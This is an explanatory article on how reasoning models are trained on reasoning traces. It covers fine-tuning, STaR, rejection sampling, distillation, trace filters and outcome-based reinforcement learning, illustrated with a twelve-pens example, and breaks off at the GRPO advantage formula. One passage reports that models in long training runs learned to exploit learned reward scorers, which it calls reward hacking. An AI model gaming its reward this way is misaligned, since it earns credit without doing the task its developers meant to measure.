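# How reasoning models are trained on reasoning traces and human approval, and which traces are rewarded

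## Reasoning traces, final answers and training scores

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, which can run from a few lines to several pages, before it answers the user. Developers teach this by having the model copy worked examples, and by having it attempt problems and then making the high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods need a person or program to decide what counts as good. It matters a lot whether that decision is based on all of the working or only the final answer.

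### What the model writes

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The model takes in the text so far, gives a probability to each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. It calculates the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training means changing these weights.

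A reasoning model outputs a reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, and then a final answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that "reasoning" describes a model that outputs an intermediate trace, and warns against expecting it to reason the way people do.

Formatting separates the reasoning trace from the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes the short template used to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, which tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert compares how two DeepSeek models respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. The ordinary model, V3, starts with the poem, while the reasoning model, R1, first writes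 several paragraphs about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhyme schemes. Traces can get very long on hard problems. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's attempts at 32,768 tokens for most of its training and at 65,536 after that.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) put eight worked examples before a question and found that large models imitated the working and got more answers right, enough to set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier version, in which models wrote intermediate computations on a "scratchpad". These prompting methods didn't change the models' weights. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which had learned through training to use its reasoning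 trace. It solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school maths exam, compared with 12% for the company's previous model. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the method. In July 2026, Raschka called reasoning models a standard part of model releases. Users can now choose how much reasoning they want. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has six settings, from "none" to "max".

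Writing out the reasoning first helps partly because each new token depends on all the text before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this with a Google model called LaMDA. When they put the reasoning after the answer, the model did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Having it write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to test whether extra computation alone explained the benefit, didn't help much either. So both the order and the content of the trace mattered, at least for that model. These results don't show that the trace is an accurate record of how the model got its answer, and the team left that question open.

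### Copying examples and scoring attempts

Supervised fine-tuning is the copying method. Developers collect pairs of a question and a target text, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the target, token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small. For one example it is:

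$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the target text, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the correct next token *y_t*, given the question and all the target tokens before it. A correct token adds 0.69 to the total if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it 0.9. For a reasoning model, the target *y* is a trace followed by a final answer, and the sum includes the tokens of both.

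A trace is usually far longer than the answer, so most of the terms in the sum come from the trace. This kind of training therefore mostly teaches the model to write traces that look like the examples. Some researchers consider that a problem. Yu and colleagues describe a variant, SFTKey, that trains on the answer tokens alone so that a long trace doesn't outweigh the answer.

The formula for the ordinary version does not guarantee that a model learns sound methods, because it has no term for whether the working is correct. It rewards a faithful copy of a bad trace as much as a faithful copy of a good one. Whether the model picks up sound methods depends on what is in the examples and how the model generalises from them. The same survey claims that fitting long traces this way forces a model to absorb "genuine problem-solving mechanics" in place of surface patterns, but it also lists overfitting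 and limited generalisation among the method's known weaknesses.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a target text. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Lambert summarises this as a loop in which the model samples several answers to each of many questions, training shifts the weights towards the correct answers, and the process repeats on the same questions. In his example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It lists the primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A small program then extracts the boxed answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77, without checking how the model reached it.

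Lambert notes that fine-tuning usually goes over the examples once or twice, while reinforcement learning can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. He says that behaviour the original model produced only occasionally becomes reliable as a result.

Many projects use both in turn. For example, *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about the layout of things in an image. It first fine-tunes the model on a trace plus an answer, using the formula above, so every token of the trace counts toward the loss. It then applies reinforcement learning on a separate set of examples, where the reward is a score for the answer plus a weighted score for correct formatting. The model still writes a trace at this stage, but the reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning in it.

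### Twelve pens

A small example makes the difference concrete. Pens cost £2 for three; what do twelve cost? Suppose a model makes four attempts.

| Trace | Working | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/3 = 4, 4×2 = 8 | £8 | Sound method, right answer |
| B | 12−3 = 9, 9−1 = 8 | £8 | Senseless method, right by accident |
| C | 12/3 = 4, 4×2 = 6 | £6 | Sound method, slip in the last step |
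| D | 12×2 = 24 | £24 | Treats £2 as the price of a single pen |

Trace B gets the right answer, £8, by subtracting the size of a pack from the number of pens and then taking away one more for no reason. For fifteen pens, the same procedure would give £11, but the right answer is £10.

In real models, too, the quality of the reasoning doesn't always match the correctness of the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA correctly answered a GSM8K problem. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and in the other two the model reached the answer by coincidence. They also read 50 traces with wrong answers. Of these, 46% were like Trace C, almost right apart from a minor mistake such as a calculation error. The other 54% were more like Trace D, with major errors in understanding or coherence.

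The figure of two lucky right answers in 50 comes from one small sample of easy problems. The 2022 model that produced them, LaMDA, was only imitating examples in its prompt, and nobody had rewarded it for reaching the right number in that experiment. Training that rewards right answers also rewards the lucky ones, and the 2022 figure does not show how common they become after such training.

### Four places where judgement gets in

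Someone has to decide which of these attempts to encourage. That decision can be made at four points in training, and how the four pen traces are treated depends on the point.

The earliest choice is which traces to copy. Before any fine-tuning, people or programs collect examples, and the model never practises anything they leave out. The examples often come from another model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a now common approach in which researchers fine-tune much smaller models on curated traces from a large reasoning model, with no reinforcement learning. In the pens example, a collector who keeps every trace with the right answer keeps A and B, and the model learns to imitate both. A collector who reads the working would throw B out and might decide that C is worth repairing.

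Lambert's prime-number example relies on checking the final answer. A checker is a program that compares the output with a known answer or tests it against a set of tests or a formal rule. For code, it usually runs the model's program on sample inputs and checks the results. Checkers take few resources to run and are consistent, and confident prose doesn't affect their scores. But a checker for the pen question gives 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D, even though B contains nonsense and the first half of C is correct.

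Another option is a step score, which rates the trace one line at a time, so C could get credit for dividing twelve by three, and B could lose marks for its pointless subtraction. A scorer that checked only the arithmetic would pass B and D, because every line in them is correct (12−3 is 9, and 12×2 is 24), and would mark down C, which has a sound method but an arithmetic slip. A useful step score has to judge whether each step makes sense for the problem, which is much harder than checking a sum. DeepSeek chose not to use learned scorers for steps or outcomes on R1's reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. Such exploitation is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

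Finally, developers can ask people which output they prefer. Many requests have no known answer to check against. Lambert's example is explaining opportunity cost to a student, where a good reply has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and no program can look those qualities up. So developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer and then supplies the reward. Reactions from a product's users, such as a thumbs-up, can serve the same purpose. The result depends on what the judges see. They can tell A from B at a glance if they read the traces, but not if they see only the final answers. A hurried judge who doesn't work out the price might well prefer a neatly written answer of £24.

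Language models often take the place of human judges. DeepSeek produced the preference pairs for R1's helpfulness reward by asking its V3 model which of two responses was better. A single training recipe can also combine several kinds of judgement, as R1's did with filtered traces, checkers and reward models.

### Who publishes the recipe

Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download also tend to publish much of their training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about theirs.

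Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. The developers released the weights for 24 of these models, but all or most of the training data for only ten. The list includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), singles out the R1 report as the clearest documentation of a reasoning recipe. The report gives the number of attempts per question (16) and the formula for each reward. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, points out that nobody knows the exact make-up of the examples in R1's first round of fine-tuning, or which data DeepSeek used in the later reinforcement learning. Even the size of that first set is unclear, since DeepSeek writes of "thousands" of examples and Lambert's textbook puts it at over 100,000.

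OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, but it covers data and training in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it used diverse, filtered datasets and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say what earned a reward. In its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave slightly more detail, naming the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers as sources of data. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

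The traces are also mostly unavailable. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users a summary instead of the raw trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety, because competitors could otherwise train their own models on them.

Companies that release open models are not always more transparent than those that keep their models closed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored in the middle of the group, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30. The index also covers topics such as energy use,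 usage data and economic effects, so a company can explain its reward formulas well and still score badly. Outsiders can run experiments on a finished model if its weights are downloadable, but the weights don't include a list of the traces used to train it.

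## How collections of reasoning traces are made and filtered

The traces that a model copies during fine-tuning come from people, the model itself or a stronger model. They are usually filtered, and a very common filter keeps only traces with the right final answer, although this lets through traces that got there by luck, such as Trace B. Some well-known collections have dropped this filter without obvious harm.

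### Traces written by people

Ordinary written solutions leave out most of the thinking behind them. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), a progress report on an early attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1, describes one way to include it. Annotators solve maths problems and record every attempt, change of direction and correction, along with their reasons and the common-sense steps that people normally skip. A language model then expands each solution from several lines to thousands of tokens, so most of the words in these "human" traces come from the model. Its instructions are to take smaller steps, pause often and write as if it were working the problem out for the first time.

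Writing traces by hand is slow and expensive, and paying people to write them doesn't guarantee good ones. In a small 2022 test, 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations of common-sense answers and were 74% more likely to prefer a model's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and didn't conclude that the model reasoned as well as a person.

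### STaR: learning from one's own right answers

That test comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, which introduced a way to manage with about ten written traces. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but no working. One round goes like this:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a trace and an answer.
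2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the trace if they match.
3. If they don't match, the program puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asks the model for a trace that leads to it. It keeps this trace if it ends in the correct answer.
4. The program deletes the hint, so the saved example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the saved traces and start the next round with the result.

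The process repeats until the scores stop improving. Without the hint, questions the model can't solve would never enter the training set, and the model would stop improving. But the hint also lets the model work backwards from the answer. A model given the hint that the twelve pens cost £8 may write Trace A, but any sums that end in 8 pass the filter, including those in Trace B.

The team tested STaR on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. It scored 68.8% after STaR without the hint and 72.5% with the hint, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the hint raised the score only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and added usable traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

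CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, and STaR will save those traces. Zelikman and colleagues found saved traces that merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question, without saying why. They also tried to collect more right answers by having the model choose tokens more randomly, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the model's working eventually became meaningless. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning.

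It also shows that STaR is close to reinforcement learning. Write *x* for a question, *y* for its known answer, and *r̂* and *ŷ* for the trace and answer that the model produces. If an attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the direction in which to change the weights is:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

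The first factor inside the brackets is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum. For right attempts, the second factor makes the whole text more likely, including the trace. Deleting a trace from a collection therefore has roughly the same effect as giving it a reward of zero.

Researchers still use both the loop and the hint. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received 2,674 questions with their correct answers and had to summarise the reasoning that connects them. It produced a usable summary for 90% of the questions within two tries. A model trained on these summaries learns to write them before the answer, although GPT-5-mini had already seen the answer when it wrote them. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and warns that such "accuracy-first" training often harms calibration, so the model's confidence becomes a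 worse guide to whether it is right.

### Rejection sampling and its taste for easy problems

In each round of STaR, the model makes one unaided attempt at each question. Rejection sampling collects many attempts and keeps the ones that pass a test. In maths, the test is usually whether the answer matches the known one. The attempts can come from the model being trained or from a stronger one.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each of *k* attempts, the chance of at least one usable trace is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the average number of usable traces is *kp*. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time yields at least one usable trace with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 0.81, but it yields only 1.6 traces on average. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields 14.4, so without a cap on traces per problem, it counts nine times as much in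 training. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing in the training data.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this skew in MetaMathQA, a popular collection built by rejection sampling with GPT-3.5. The hardest of five levels had the most questions in the original problem set. After sampling, 51.1% of the questions at that level had no correct response, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

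Their remedy is to keep sampling responses to hard problems. One version samples until every problem has 40 correct responses. The other sets a target that grows with the share of failed attempts, up to 192 correct responses for the hardest problems. Both versions stop after a fixed number of attempts. Each produced a collection of about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better than models trained on the same number of examples from plain rejection sampling. Training on the new data raised the score of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, from 21.2% to 46.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

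Extra attempts at hard problems can add many traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred at any problem gets the right answer by nonsense. On an easy problem with 89 sound solutions per hundred attempts, one saved trace in 90 is nonsense. On a hard problem with one sound solution per hundred, half of the saved traces are nonsense, and sampling until 40 are saved doesn't improve the ratio. The real rate of lucky answers must be much higher for multiple-choice questions than for problems whose answer is a ten-digit number. Tong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a right answer doesn't prove the steps right, but they set the issue aside.

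### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the traces of a larger "teacher". Distillation became the usual way to build open collections once models with visible traces appeared. DeepSeek used it to train a family of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, and also filtered the traces for R1's own fine-tuning. Other groups followed with far fewer examples. Bespoke-Stratos, from January 2025, has about 16,700 from R1.

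Besides answers, the student model picks up the teacher's way of splitting up problems, expressions of doubt, formatting, tool use and habits about when to stop, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and reports. The student can also misidentify itself as another model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mentions that getting a model to identify itself correctly takes a fair amount of work when so much of its training data comes from other models.

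A model that is better at solving problems doesn't always produce better traces for training other models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model that scored lower on average. R1 was ahead by 23 points on one set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet models trained on QwQ-32B's traces did better than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points on average with code questions and 2.6 with maths questions. The experiment doesn't show why they did better.

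### What each filter counts as success

People who collect reasoning traces combine several filters. The table shows the results of applying the usual ones to the four pen traces. Trace A is sound, B reaches the right answer by accident, C has a mistake in its last step, and D relies on a misread price.

| Filter | What it counts as success | Effect on the pen traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The final answer matches the known one | Keeps A and B, drops C and D |
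| Readable | The trace is complete and its formatting is intact | Keeps all four |
| One language | The trace stays in the chosen language | Keeps all four |
| Not too long | The example fits under a token limit | Keeps all four |
| Hard enough | A chosen model fails the question | Drops all four if that model can price twelve pens |
| Not in the test sets | The question doesn't overlap with a test question | Keeps or drops all four together |

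Of the six filters, only the answer filter separates any of the traces, and it groups B with A. Applying all six in sequence doesn't separate A from B either, because B is short, tidy and in English.

Formatting and length filters usually remove very little. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) starts from 545,844 English chat records in an open collection from Nvidia. Its filters remove 428 records with an unfinished reasoning section and 9,158 longer than 8,192 tokens, less than 2% in total. The filters for Olmo 3, which remove cut-off traces, empty answers and unsuitable licences, each take out between 0 and 1% of most sources. Length limits remove a larger share of the traces for hard problems, because those traces tend to be longer.

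Language filters matter more for traces that aren't in English. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic AI system, reports that translating English traces into Arabic mixed the two languages and made the traces worse. The developers therefore had three Qwen models reason in Arabic from the start, by beginning each trace with an Arabic phrase. A larger model then compared the final answers with the known solutions, and only traces with correct answers went on to the language filter.

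Li and colleagues point out that the same problem may be out of reach for one model, useful for another and trivial for a third, so "hard" means little unless the collector says which model attempted the problem. Many collectors use the length of a model's response as a rough sign of difficulty. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) picks hard examples by measuring how badly a slightly altered copy of the model predicts just the first 100 tokens of a trace. The method beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% and used 91% fewer tokens. It can't be selecting for correctness, because it chooses a trace long before the final answer appears.

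Collectors typically keep test questions out of the training data by searching for shared wording. Under one common rule, they drop any training question that shares eight consecutive words with a test question. This catches copies but would miss a thoroughly reworded question.

### A thousand examples or a million

In early 2025 two teams showed that very small collections could work. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. The team then removed every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these, they picked subjects at random and drew questions from each, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 examples across 50 subjects.

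Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths exam, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training instead on a thousand examples chosen at random from the cleaned pool gave 36.7%, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% but took 56 times as much computing.

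That exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few problems looks large as a percentage. Careful selection beat random selection by four problems, and the full pool beat careful selection by one. The paper's error range for the full pool runs from 13 points worse than careful selection to 20 points better. On MATH500, a test with 500 problems, careful selection beat random selection by just 2.4 points (93.0% against 90.6%).

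The s1 team did not filter its collection for correct answers. A language model graded 53.6% of the 1,000 examples as correct, and the team kept the rest because it cared more about capturing the process of reasoning than about correct solutions. In a later version with traces from R1, 63.0% were graded as correct. A model can therefore learn a lot about writing useful traces from a collection in which nearly half the answers are wrong, although this doesn't show that the wrong examples help.

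Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) did require correct answers in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those that R1 and similar models solved too often, which left 817. They collected solutions from people and several models, kept the correct ones, and read them together to decide what made a good trace. They chose clear organisation, fuller explanation at the difficult points and frequent checking, and used rules and a language model to select for these. This is the only filter described here that might reject Trace B, if whoever applies it notices that the subtraction makes no sense.

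The same Qwen model averaged 72.8% over ten tests when trained on those 817 examples. It averaged 58.3% when trained on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, and 32.3% when trained on 100,000 from an older maths collection, well below its 49.9% before this training. To test the effect of trace quality, the team graded solutions to 500 of the problems on a five-point scale and trained a separate model on each grade. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. In another experiment, training on harder problems raised the AIME score by about 16 points, but the hard set consisted of past AIME problems, so some of that gain may come from their similarity to the test.

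Both teams think that their examples bring out skills the model already has. LIMO tests this by training Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size with less maths in its original training, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer Qwen2.5-32B. Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable because they test models differently. Before training on either paper's examples, Qwen2.5-32B scores 26.7% on AIME in s1 and 16.5% in LIMO.

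OpenThoughts is the best evidence on large collections, because Guha and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, typically building a set of 31,600 examples and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. The choice of questions mattered most. Models trained on the best source of code questions scored 17 points higher than those trained on the worst. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16. Picking hard questions, or questions that drew long responses from a model, added 4 to 6 points over picking at random. Using 16 traces per question worked about as well as using more questions with one trace each.

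No answer filter clearly beat using all the traces in any subject, so the final collection of 1.2 million examples has no answer filter. For maths questions, training on a random half of the traces gave an average score of 41.6%. Keeping only traces that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%, and removing traces that weren't in English gave 41.1%. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the final collection scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, against 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

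Correctness can still matter. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that in later OpenThoughts experiments answer checking hurt models with 7 billion weights but helped those with 32 billion. A filter might do harm because it removes hard questions, as the rejection-sampling arithmetic shows, and traces like C, where nearly all the working is good. The judge in the maths experiment was also a language model, which makes mistakes.

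The results favoring small and large collections may conflict less than they seem to. LIMO did better in its own comparison, which used a 32-billion-weight model. When Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model, the large collection did better than both LIMO and the later version of s1. If small collections mostly bring out skills a model already has, a bigger model has more skills to bring out. Each team also tested its own collection against its rivals', which usually favors the team's own.

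### Keeping the wrong turns

Qin and colleagues thought the key to o1 was examples of noticing mistakes, which traces that go straight to the answer don't contain. They made traces with such examples from only 327 questions. For each question, a small maths model built a tree of possible solutions by proposing several next steps at every point, and OpenAI's o1-mini marked each step right or wrong. A program then followed the tree to a correct answer, going down some wrong branches and back up on the way, and wrote out the whole route with o1-mini's reasons for rejecting the bad steps. These raw traces were hard to read and models trained on them did poorly, so the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite them into smoother prose that kept the mistakes and corrections.

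In the pens example, such a trace could begin with D's mistake, 12×2 = 24, correct it by stating that £2 buys three pens, and finish with A's method. Because it ends with the right answer, £8, it would pass a filter that checks only final answers, even though it contains a mistake.

The comparison set used the direct routes through the same 327 trees. On a 500-problem maths test, one starting model scored 47.0% after training on traces with wrong turns and 38.6% after training on the direct routes. Another scored 42.8% and 34.8%. These are large gains for so few examples, and using the same trees for both sets makes this a fairer test than most. But the traces with wrong turns were also longer, and the paper describes polishing by GPT-4o only for them. Some of the gain could come from the extra text or the polishing.

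### Open collections in 2026

The basic method hasn't changed much. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes current practice as collecting traces from strong models and filtering them for difficulty and variety, largely with other language models. It warns that adding data without such care can make a model worse.

The teachers are more varied than they were in early 2025, when R1 generated most of the traces. *SoFT* (2026) assembles 36,000 examples from open sources that include traces from the Chinese models GLM and Kimi, from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and from a fourth OpenThoughts collection. It also records how thoroughly each answer was checked. About 20,000 examples are labeled as verified, either by the team or by the original source. Another 2,000 were checked by agreement between answers, and nearly 14,000 have no verified answer. Without such labels, people who train on a mixture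 can't tell these kinds of examples apart.

The bigger change is that some collections now record a model doing a task instead of writing out a solution. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) released 100,000 traces in which a model uses a computer to fix software or carry out other tasks, issuing commands and reading the results. Qwen3-32B trained on these traces averaged 44.8% on seven tests of such work, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model trained on open data, which used more than twice as many examples.

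As with the maths collections, the choice of tasks mattered most, and the strongest model wasn't necessarily the best teacher. Traces with more back-and-forth between model and computer made better training data. Variety helped more than it had in maths. Four to eight sources of tasks beat one, because the best single source helped mainly with one kind of test. It is unclear whether harder tasks make better training data. Choosing the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5, which are probably the harder ones, raised the average score from 14.1% to 17.4%, but choosing those with the shortest responses also raised it, to 16.0%.

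Collectors can also filter records of this kind too heavily. Li and colleagues warn that cleaned-up records of successes leave out the failed commands, retries and recoveries, so a model trained to imitate them gets no examples of what to do after something goes wrong.

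## Rewarding the right answer, and how one score changes a whole trace

A filter can only keep an example or throw it away. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, because a low score makes the model less likely to write the same thing again. In the simplest version, a checker gives each attempt a single score, and training applies it to every token, including those in the trace, which the checker does not grade.

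### Answers, tests and proofs

In maths, checkers such as the one in *DeepSeek-R1* compare a boxed final answer with the known one. This is harder than it sounds, because the same number can be written in many ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4. *DAPO* (2025), a training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released with its code, avoided the problem by changing the questions. Where an answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a+b+c. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 questions, all with integer answers. Integers are easy to compare, but a model is also more likely to guess one correctly.

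A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover, so the quality of the reward depends on whoever wrote the tests.

Proof checkers are the strictest kind. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Isabelle checks that every line follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic. *DAPO* lists theorem proving, programming and competition maths as areas where rewards of this kind have worked. Even this check covers only the formal proof, so the informal working that the model wrote beforehand can contain anything.

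Some checkers give partial credit. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a small Llama model on the school maths problems of GSM8K using a sliding scale. An exact match earned 3 points, an answer within 10% of the right number earned 0.9, and one within 20% earned 0.5. Any other wrong answer lost 1.5 points, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2.5. The scale measures only how close the final number is, so a model that prices twelve pens at £7.50 earns 0.9 whatever its method. Trace C, which has a sound method and one slip, answers £6 and loses 1.5 points, the same as Trace D, which misread the price.

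### Rules on format, language and length

Developers usually add a few simple rules. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a format reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and weighted it the same as the accuracy reward.

R1-Zero's traces sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a language reward when it trained R1:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

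This reward depends only on the trace's vocabulary, so Trace B would get the full reward. DeepSeek found that the rule made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but kept it because people prefer traces they can read.

Length needs a rule because developers cap the number of tokens, and an attempt that hits the cap may never reach an answer. Many training systems simply score such attempts as failures. The *DAPO* team objected that this can punish sound reasoning just for running long. When the team left the cut-off attempts out of training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%. The team later added a penalty that grows gradually. With |*o*| for the number of tokens in an attempt, it is:

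$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct attempt of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

These rules can harm training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves out format rewards on the grounds that they can stop a model from exploring. Ahmadi and colleagues gave up to 5 points for correct tags, more than the 3 they gave for an exact answer. They then had another language model write 50 more reward rules and tested combinations of them. On a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall, the model trained with the basic rules alone scored 0.609, and the one trained with the best combination scored 0.795. When they added five rules at random, the score was 0.047, which means the trained model had practically stopped working.

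### One number for the whole attempt

Write *x* for a question, *a* for its known answer and *o* for an attempt, meaning the trace and final answer together. The plain outcome reward is:

$$R(x,o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } o \text{ matches } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use exactly this rule. *DAPO* uses 1 and −1.

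The model, however, produces an attempt one token at a time. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the outcome reward as a series of scores, one per token, all 0 except the last, which is *R*. They attribute the credit assignment problem to this. A trace may contain ten thousand tokens, and the single score at the end doesn't show which of them helped.

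The standard method doesn't try to find out. It changes the weights so as to raise the average reward, and the direction of that change follows from a short calculation. The average reward on a question is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its reward:

$$J = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(x,o)$$

Changing the weights θ changes only the probabilities. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, the direction of steepest increase is:

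$$\nabla J = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(x,o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

This is again an average over the model's own attempts, so developers can estimate it by sampling a few. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,o) \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}) \right]$$

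This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position. The reward is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term equally. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a positive score makes a token more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong attempts would have no effect on the update, as in STaR. To learn from them as well, developers subtract a baseline *b* from every reward. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, as long as *b* doesn't depend on the attempt. The extra term is *b* times the sum of π∇log π over all attempts. That sum is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Subtracting a baseline near the average reward makes the gradient estimate less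 noisy and turns below-average attempts into negative examples.

### Comparing an attempt with its group

The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older method that many developers use for chatbots, trains a second model to predict the reward, and this model is usually about as big as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which has become especially popular for reasoning. One round works like this:

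1. The model writes a group of *G* attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and R1 and *DAPO* used 16.
2. A checker or reward model scores each attempt.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.
4. Every token in an attempt gets the resulting number, and training makes these tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

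The number from the third step is the advantage:

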